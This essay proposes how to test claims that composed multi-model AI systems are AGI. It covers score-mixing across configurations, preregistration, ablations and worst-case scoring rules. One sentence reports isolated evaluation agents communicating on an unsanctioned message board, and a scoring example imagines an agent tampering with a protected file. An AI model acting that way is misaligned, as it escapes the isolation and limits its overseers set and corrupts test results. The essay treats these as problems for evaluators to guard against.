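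A new model can usually do what the previous one did, but it may be worse at some things, so evidence from earlier models doesn't always carry over. Ethan Mollick relied on the usual pattern when he credited three different GPT models with passing parts of one Metaculus question. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark of economically important tasks, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Yet on OpenAI's own test of finding details in very long texts, Astra scored 96.3%, up from Sol's 73.8%, so knowing only that Sol was good with long texts would not have been enough to predict both results.

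Imitation Game results may be especially unsafe to carry over from one configuration to another. A developer could train a later model to say plainly that it is an AI, which would make it worse at passing for a human.

The same caution applies to failures. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. This isn't a result for the September version of Astra, but that version is unlikely to have met the standard either, since OpenAI released 6.2 as an improvement.

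### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two days after Huang's post, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, though many readers must have taken the proof as further evidence for the claims about Astra. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's post of the same title (2026), the internal model's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and verify it.

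The AGI Society concludes that abilities shown across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That seems right, though Astra still deserves some credit. It wrote the proof in Lean, and it also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best previous figure was 240. If someone instead made a claim about the internal model and Astra together, as a composed system, the pair would have to take the other tests too, and Astra's scores on them would not be enough.

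When the society published its review, it described the Navier–Stokes proof as still subject to independent scrutiny. However, anyone can check the Lean version by computer, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved. The proof establishes statements C and D in the official version of the problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, which adds that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and called the institute's process for awarding the prize "deliberately unhurried".

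OpenAI's proof allows an outside force to push the fluid. Many mathematicians care more about the case without one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a paper on that case, which they had worked on with the help of AI. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the calculation their argument depends on was still unpublished the next day. Even if the argument holds, it will not be a result for Astra.

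### Ten criteria at 95% each

Even one fixed system can have trouble meeting every criterion in a definition, because its performance varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose there are ten criteria, and the system passes each with probability 95%. If the results are independent, it passes all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The chance of passing at least eight is the sum of the chances of passing ten, nine and eight:

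$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} + 45 \times 0.05^{2} \times 0.95^{8} \approx 99\%.$$

The 10 is the number of ways to fail one test, and the 45 is the number of ways to fail two.

Now suppose that a company has five versions of the system, equally good and also independent of one another. It gives each version all ten tests once, and counts a test as passed if any version passed it. The last column shows how often the company could report a full set of passes:

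| Chance of passing each test | One version passes all ten | One version passes at least eight | Every test passed by some version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 90% |

In the bottom row, each version fails four tests in ten on average, and the chance that any of the five passes every test is about 3%. Yet by combining their results, the company could report a full set of passes nine times out of ten. Real versions of one system share many weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller, but the error would always be in the company's favour.

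Whether failures are independent also matters for a single version. It passes all ten tests 95% of the time if its failures all fall on the same one run in twenty, but only 50% of the time if no two failures fall on the same run. The 60% figure is therefore an illustration, and a tester would have to run the whole set several times to measure the real one.

Allowing retakes is a less obvious way of adding up results. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, its chance of passing all ten is about 60%. Letting it retake each failed test once raises that chance to about 98%, even though the system is no more reliable.

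A rule that allows a few failures can avoid rejecting a good system for one unlucky result. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage use such a rule in a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks and, according to the AGI Society, treat success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting published proofs into a form a computer can check.

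A system with a 95% chance of succeeding at each task would almost certainly reach eight. But under the rule, an occasional failure counts the same as a complete inability. A system that always succeeded at eight tasks and could never do the other two would pass every time, although Hendrycks and colleagues would probably deny that it was AGI if it failed those two because it lacked a basic ability.

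Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Three require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system may miss only two tasks, so it would have to complete at least one of these three, which very few people can do. Forrester also complains that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but used the bet instead when he answered Huang. This is a fair objection to switching criteria during an argument, though Huang had given Marcus no criterion to answer.

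It also matters which system achieves each of the eight successes. If one model follows the film, a second writes the legal briefs and a third converts the proofs, AI has done three of the tasks, but no system has done more than one. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence about the task of converting proofs. The internal model's discovery counts towards a different task and was made by a different system.

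### Scores from different settings

A table of scores can mix configurations even when a column is labelled with a single model's name. OpenAI's launch table for Astra shows the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, so different rows may come from different settings. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and says that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. For a coding benchmark, it added an instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions, similar to part of the instructions its coding agent normally receives.

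OpenAI discloses all of this, and most of it probably makes little difference, but the configuration does matter for the cybersecurity scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it uses in production. The version it released to customers refuses to create even a demonstration attack. If a definition required both this skill and the production safeguards, the published results would not show that any one configuration met it.

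Other companies' columns have the same problem. Some of the results listed under the name of Anthropic's Claude Fable are joint results with another model. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on medical questions, it let Claude Opus 5 answer those that Fable's safeguards blocked. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable's overall score also comes from a setting "with fallback", and the coding scores come from each company's own harness.

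Published scores can also change while the model's name stays the same. TNW reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. One was Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

A setting that improves one version of a model may make the next version perform worse. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions on how its models should work, and that some of these now worsened Astra's performance. So a company can't assume that earlier results will still hold when it puts a new model in an old harness.

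A composed system has many more possible configurations than a single model. Five models with six levels of reasoning effort each can run in $6^5 = 7{,}776$ combinations, not counting changes to instructions or components. The pool of models behind a product such as Fugu changes while the product keeps its name, so scores from June and August may belong to different systems. Since a router sends tasks to different models, a customer may not notice when one of them has been removed.

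If fixed software chooses among several models or settings for each task, the whole system is one configuration, and everything it passes can be counted. GPT-5's "Auto" mode, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, chooses how much to reason before anyone knows which choice will score best, whereas a company that publishes the highest score at any setting picks the setting after seeing the results.

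A company with five versions that each pass some of the ten tests could put a router in front of them and submit the combination as a new system. The new system would have to take all ten tests again, because the router might send a task to the wrong version.

### Who rules on a claim

The developer is best placed to know which version took which test, and it can run the missing ones, but it gains if evidence like this is judged to be enough. Brockman partly avoided this conflict of interest by leaving the decision to users. However, users with different definitions will reach different verdicts, and few can see which configuration produced a score.

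Metaculus has outsiders decide doubtful cases, by a vote of the question's author and two AI experts. They are bound by wording that Metaculus published years before the candidate existed, which is a considerable advantage. However, they may know only what the developer tells them. If a company announced that its system had passed all four tasks, but different versions had passed them, the voters would have to know to ask whether a single version had passed them all.

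Under OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement of October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome, so the two companies had opposing interests and a good reason to want a third party. Such a panel could also demand confidential test records. However, the companies' public announcement didn't say which definition the panel would apply, and without one the experts would have had to agree on a definition first.

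The provision is probably gone from the Microsoft agreement. In the September interview, Stratechery's interviewer said AGI was "finally, I think," out of the agreement, and Brockman didn't disagree. If so, OpenAI no longer needs the panel's approval to call a system AGI, and its executives' remarks at the launch had no such contractual effect.

The organisations that run benchmarks could also decide whether a system is AGI, but they may be reluctant to. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. If Walsh is right, whoever decides will have to combine several results and know whether those results belong to one system.

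A single examination could avoid some of the problems with combining results. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs tasks that neither the AI nor the human it competes with has seen in advance. If the company uses the same configuration throughout the test, it has no results from other configurations to add up. However, one judge can set only a limited number of tasks, and a different judge might have set one that the system could not do.

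## What a test of a composed system would have to specify

A company that claims a composed system is AGI could settle most of the likely disputes before testing begins, and it could use published guidance for much of this. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). The network excluded tests of agents from its scope but noted that many of its practices also apply to them.

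Neither document is a procedure for judging AGI claims. In the protocol below, "published" means that existing guidance or research recommends or uses the step. "Inferred" means that the step goes beyond that work and is based on problems that composed systems have raised, such as claims that add together the tests passed by different versions of a system.

| Step | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
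| 1. Name the definition, the human comparison and the pass mark | Picking a definition after seeing the results | Published, except for its use on AGI claims |
| 2. List every component, tool and human role | Crediting the system with someone else's work | Published for models, harnesses and human roles; inferred for each component of a product |
| 3. Freeze the configuration | Adding up passes by different versions | Published for recording versions; inferred for making one version take every test |
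| 4. Fix the money, time and attempts allowed | Buying a pass with computation or retakes | Published |
| 5. Use held-out tasks, some in fields with no specialist component | Mistaking preparation for generality | Published for held-out tasks; inferred for the choice of fields |
| 6. Include tasks that need several abilities at once, and memory across sessions | Passing parts that cannot work together | Published as separate proposals; inferred as a requirement |
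| 7. Run the best component alone on the same budget | Crediting the combination with what one model can do | Published in research on teams; inferred for AGI claims |
| 8. Run ablations | Misjudging which parts matter | Published |
| 9. State the rule for combining scores | Hiding a failure in an average | Published |

### Definition, parts and budgets

The International Network asks testers to define precisely what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests. It also recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the results report, before they start work on the model. For a claim of AGI, testers would register a published definition, the people the system has to match and the pass mark. A company could test its system against several definitions if it registered them all and published every verdict,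 so that it couldn't report only the ones it liked.

The list of parts needs more detail than people usually give. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that used different harnesses and gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still didn't know which score to cite. They then graded eight well-known agent benchmark papers on what each disclosed about the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and failures. The eight papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents, and none gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the grading, so the exact figures could shift, but the gap is large.

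Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the harness's version, its instructions to the model, its tools, its stopping rule and an exact copy of the software environment. A test of a composed system would have to specify similar details for every component, and also which components have access to one another's work.

The test would also have to list the people involved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that 88% of 24 systems stated where people could step in. Only 38% came with random seeds or records of their runs, which outsiders could use to check how large a role people had.

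Freezing the configuration means that the builders may not replace a model or rewrite an instruction until the test is over. The system should still be able to learn, because a test of memory requires it to change, whether it writes notes or adjusts its own weights. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a format for describing a harness, including changes made during a run, which would help testers distinguish the system's own changes from the builders' changes.

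Builders who rent other companies' models can't fully guarantee that the models stay the same throughout a test, because providers sometimes redirect a model's public name to a newer version without announcing it. Repeating some of the first tasks at the end would reveal a large change. Testers should also verify that separate runs are isolated from each other. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

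The test has to set a budget for money, time and attempts, because a composed system can raise its score by using more of any of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two methods can be equally accurate even when one uses a thousand times as many tokens as the other.

Even if a system gets only one attempt at each task in a run, testers should repeat the whole test several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research that ran each task five times, explains that repeats help distinguish a missing ability from unreliability. If two systems both succeed 80% of the time, the one that always fails the same fifth of the tasks probably lacks an ability, while the one that fails unpredictably on different tasks has the ability but is unreliable. The comment also recommends rewording the instructions between runs, because the researchers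 found that agents often coped with technical faults but failed when someone phrased a request differently.

### Tasks that nobody prepared for

The International Network advises testers who adjust prompts or settings to do so on one set of tasks, typically 70 to 80% of the total, and to keep the rest for the final score. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers. The programme begins with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

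Keeping the questions secret offers less protection if the builder knows the subjects. A builder who expects genomics questions can add a genomics model without seeing them. The tester should therefore choose some fields after receiving the frozen list of parts, pick ones that no part specializes in, and publish those scores separately. If the builder keeps the parts secret, the tester could draw fields at random from a long list. The builder could still prepare for all of them, but at much greater expense, and a system with specialists for every field on a long enough list would be fairly general anyway.

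### Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test

A tester could also have a computer generate the tasks. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a test for any person, animal or machine, however intelligent or fast. The paper calls it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

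As in Legg and Hutter's framework, the subject acts in a series of environments and receives rewards. In one example, it moves around a grid of nine by nine cells. It earns more the closer it is to an object called Good and the farther it is from one called Evil, so it has to work out how each of them moves. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and random actions earn zero on average. The test then works as follows:

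1. The complexity level, $\xi$, starts at 1, and the time limit, $\tau$, starts at a microsecond.
2. The software picks an environment near that level that the subject has not yet met.
3. The subject acts until the time runs out, and the software records its average reward, $r$.
4. The level changes to $\xi + \xi r/2$, and the time limit grows by half.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tester stops it. The score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

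A subject at level 4 that earns an average reward of 0.5 moves up to level 5. If it earns −0.5, it drops to level 3. The time limit grows quickly and exceeds one second after 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total. A subject might fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but its level falls only in proportion to its negative rewards, which count towards its score.

This design is useful for testing composed systems because the environments never repeat, and if their range is broad enough, no builder could prepare a specialist for each. But it penalizes slow teams. Models that confer for a minute before acting would earn nothing in any shorter round, although a long test reduces the effect. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that limits the number of actions rather than the time.

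The anytime test was less successful in practice. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that a prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", although its results did not show a lack of universality. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had also left open how long a person would need to take the test for a reliable score. For now, the test is more useful for producing unfamiliar tasks than for measuring a system against human level.

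### Household tasks that need several abilities

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, argue that what distinguishes AGI from earlier AI is the ability to do tasks that combine many abilities. They based eight such tasks on what children learn to do by about the age of six, and tested 17 models in a simulated home. At each step, a model received views in three directions and a written list of the objects around it, and replied with a command such as picking up a cup. Scores are out of 100:

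| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Best of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 68.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Counting objects | 48.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting tables | 26.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Tidying rooms | 22.8 | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Packing baggage | 12.4 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Building with blocks | 10.0 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Finding out what buttons do | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
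| **Average** | **24.5** | **21.5** | **24.5** |

The models did best at choosing a gift, which requires only a written answer. They did worst when they had to press buttons to discover which doors, fans and lights each button controlled. The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out memory systems, document search and extra tools, so the scores don't show how a composed system would do.

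The results also don't show why the models failed. A model might plan well and be unable to place a block accurately. The International Network advises testers to measure the parts of an ability separately, which would help here. Suppose a system sees, plans and moves correctly 90% of the time each, and a task needs each ability once. If the failures are independent, the system should succeed on

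$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

of such tasks. A result near 73% would suggest that the components work together properly. If the result were 40%, the tester would look for a fault in how they exchange information.

Some combined tasks should also extend over several sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues already test whether a system remembers something in a new session, after it has had other experiences. With a composed system, the tester can also check that the memory reaches the component that needs it. For example, someone tells the system aloud on Monday how a client wants invoices laid out, and on Friday the system has to write a program that prints them that way.

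### The best component alone, and ablations

Testers must also run the same test on the best component, with the same budget and tools. They should choose that component by its results on the tuning tasks, since the one that does best on the final test may have been lucky. It also needs a harness that suits it, because a harness built for five models might force a single model to write messages to models that are not running. *EvoX* (2026), a paper on agent harnesses, distinguishes the conditions that testers lock, those that all candidates share and those that belong to a particular harness.

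*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) warns that even with disclosure, people may still choose whichever harness favours their case. A fair comparison would fix the single model's harness in the registered plan too.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) provides a good design for ablations. It compares agents on the same task and the same repetition while changing one component at a time, either the model or the harness. This takes many runs, and its main comparison called for 35,472 attempts with 72 configurations. Five models can form 31 groups, so testing every group on 100 tasks, five times each, would take 15,500 runs. Removing each model in turn and then replacing the orchestrator with a simple router takes only 3,000. This smaller test misses the contribution of components that can stand in for each other, so testers should also remove groups of models that do similar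 work.

If only the behaviour of the whole counts, these comparisons can't overturn a pass, but they show whether combining the models produced it.

### Averages, worst cases and thresholds

The last step is the rule for turning many scores into a verdict. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes one that is much stricter than an average. It starts with a battery, meaning a collection of tasks with a rule for sampling and scoring them. A system's score on one battery is its expected score on a task drawn from it:

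$$S(\pi, \mathcal{B}) = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{B}} \mu_{\mathcal{B}}(\tau)\, s_\tau(\pi)$$

Chojecki then groups batteries into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score for a family is its worst result on any battery in it:

$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{\mathcal{B} \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, \mathcal{B})$$

To reach a level, the system has to meet a threshold in every family:

$$F_f(\pi) \geq \theta_{f,\ell} \quad \text{for every family } f$$

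- $\pi$ is the system, and $s_\tau(\pi)$ is its score from 0 to 1 on task $\tau$ with a fixed budget.
- $\mu_{\mathcal{B}}(\tau)$ is the probability of drawing task $\tau$ from battery $\mathcal{B}$.
- $F(\pi, \mathcal{B})$ is either $S$ itself or a version that penalises heavy use of resources.
- $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the set of batteries in family $f$, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach.
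- $\theta_{f,\ell}$ is the threshold for family $f$ at level $\ell$.

Suppose a system scores 92%, 88% and 61% on three memory batteries. Its memory score is the lowest of the three, 61%, rather than the average of about 80%, so it fails a threshold of 70% however well it does at everything else. This rule would expose a composed system that had a specialist for two kinds of memory and nothing for the third. The system must also stay above the threshold when testers slightly change the tasks or the environment.

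A worst-case score depends partly on how many batteries are run, because each extra one can lower the score but never raise it. Nobody can run every possible battery, so a company could raise its score by running fewer. Chance also matters more, because the lowest of many noisy results is probably partly bad luck. The registered plan would therefore have to fix the number of batteries and repeats. Chojecki shows that a well-spread sample of batteries can stand in for the rest if scores change smoothly from one battery to similar ones, but the scores of a set of specialists may well change abruptly.

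The scale has five levels. Systems at the lowest level need supervision at every step, while those at the highest, which Chojecki labels "AGI", keep improving themselves across varied batteries of tests without help. This definition is unusually demanding, since most people would call a person intelligent even if their abilities had stopped growing. The paper gives the form of the rule but sets no numerical thresholds and tests no systems, so for now whoever writes the test plan has to choose the thresholds.

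Tasks with several parts need a scoring rule as well. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares harnesses, uses

$$Q_i = g_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if part $j$ of task $i$ passes every check and 0 if it does not, $w_{ij}$ is that part's weight, and $g_i$ is 1 unless the system does something prohibited, which makes it 0. In one example, an agent cleans sales data correctly but fails on the final report, which has a weight of 0.21, and so scores 0.79. Had it tampered with a protected file, it would have scored zero. This suits a team of models, because one member's good work can't make up for serious damage by another.

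### Which people to compare the system with

Definitions compare AI with different people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill each task requires. OpenAI's charter mentions only "humans" doing economically valuable work, which could mean individual workers or the teams they belong to. In the invented scores below, each candidate investigates a suspected fraud:

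| | Contracts | Accounts | Interviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adult with no training | 35 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Accountant | 50 | 90 | 55 | 65 |
| Lawyer, accountant and interviewer together | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Composed system | 80 | 85 | 75 | 80 |

The system easily outperforms the untrained adult. It has a higher average than the accountant but is worse at accounting, so how it compares with a skilled professional depends on whether that person has to do the whole investigation or only the accounting. The team is better than the system at everything.

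Most definitions of AGI refer to the abilities of a human, so a test need not compare a system of five models with five people. Comparing the system with skilled adults task by task is already stricter than comparing it with one person, because no individual is skilled at most cognitive tasks and the comparison uses a different person for each field. If a company claims that its system can replace a department, the right comparison is a team with its usual software and time to confer.

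Someone has to test whichever people the plan names. Zhang and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that people could reliably do the household tasks in their test. That is plausible for setting a table, but without human scores nobody can say how close a model's 29 out of 100 is to a six-year-old's score. ARC Prize tested people but did not select them for skill at puzzles, so its baseline suits a comparison with ordinary adults but would be too low for a claim about experts.

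Equal budgets are also hard to define across people and machines. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a tester's brain used on each game would have cost about 0.067 cents as electricity, while the tester was paid about $13, almost 20,000 times as much. For a claim about replacing workers, wages are the relevant cost because they are what an employer pays.

### Five models take the test

Suppose a company claims that its system, Quint, is AGI. In Quint, a general language model plans and delegates, and four other models handle mathematics and programming, images, speech, and memory. The memory model adjusts its own weights after each session. Quint's only tool is a place to run code. A technician may restart Quint but cannot see the tasks. The company freezes this configuration on 1 March and registers four definitions, one for each view of AGI.

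For the view that only behaviour counts, the testers use 100 kinds of held-out task, and Quint must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on 80 of them. People and systems get two hours for each task, one attempt and somewhere to run code, and every system may spend $20. Sixty kinds are in fields where one of the four specialists can do much of the work, and the testers chose the other 40 because none can. They run the whole test five times and average the results:

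| Configuration, on the same budget | Covered fields (60) | Other fields (40) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quint | 57 | 27 | 84 |
| The planning model alone | 50 | 28 | 78 |
| A simple router in place of the planner's delegation | 52 | 27 | 79 |
| Quint without its memory model | 53 | 24 | 77 |

Quint passes the test, but its best component would have failed on its own. A router adds only one kind of task to what that component can do, so most of Quint's advantage comes from how the planner divides the work. The entire advantage is in the covered fields.

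The pass therefore depends on the mix of fields. Quint matches skilled adults on 95% of the kinds of task in covered fields and 67.5% in other fields. If the testers had chosen 40 kinds from covered fields and 60 from other fields, Quint would have matched skilled adults on about 78 or 79 and failed. The result also depends on the rule for combining scores. Quint passed 11 of the 20 kinds of task that need several abilities at once, or 55%, so it would also have failed if the plan had required 70% in every family. If the plan had compared Quint with professionals at the 90th percentile instead of skilled adults, it would have matched them on 46 kinds of task, and it would have matched teams of five on 31.

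Quint explains its work clearly, which bears on whether it is a unified system. As a further check, the testers told it a new rule aloud, and its programs followed the rule in 14 of 20 trials. The judges disagree about whether the mathematics model, which was trained partly on exam questions, is a sub-system specialised for the test, and the wording of the Metaculus clause doesn't settle it.

Quint scores 92% across the ten abilities when the memory model is counted as part of the system, including 6 points out of 10 for storing new memories. If the testers treated the memory model as an outside tool and removed it, the storage score would drop to zero and the total to 86%. Full marks are necessary, so Quint fails either way, and the testers don't need to decide whether the memory model is a workaround.

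Finally, the testers give Quint 30 skills to learn that its builders could not have foreseen. It learns 22 of them, needing 13 practice attempts for every 10 that people needed. By the formula ARC Prize uses for its games, its efficiency on those 22 skills is $(10/13)^2$, or about 59%. Counting the eight skills it never learned would lower that figure.

| View of AGI | Quint's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
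| Only the behaviour of the whole counts | Matches skilled adults on 84 kinds of task; needed 80 | Met |
| AGI must be one unified system | Explains its work, but the judges disagree about one component | Undecided |
| AGI needs every basic ability without workarounds | 92%, or 86% without the memory model; needed 100% | Not met |
| AGI learns new skills as efficiently as people | Learned 22 of 30 skills, with 30% more practice than people | Not met |

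The company can accurately announce that the 1 March version of Quint matched the median skilled adult on 84 of 100 kinds of task, using up to $20 and two hours per task. It can call that version AGI if it names the first definition and publishes the verdicts under the other three alongside the claim.
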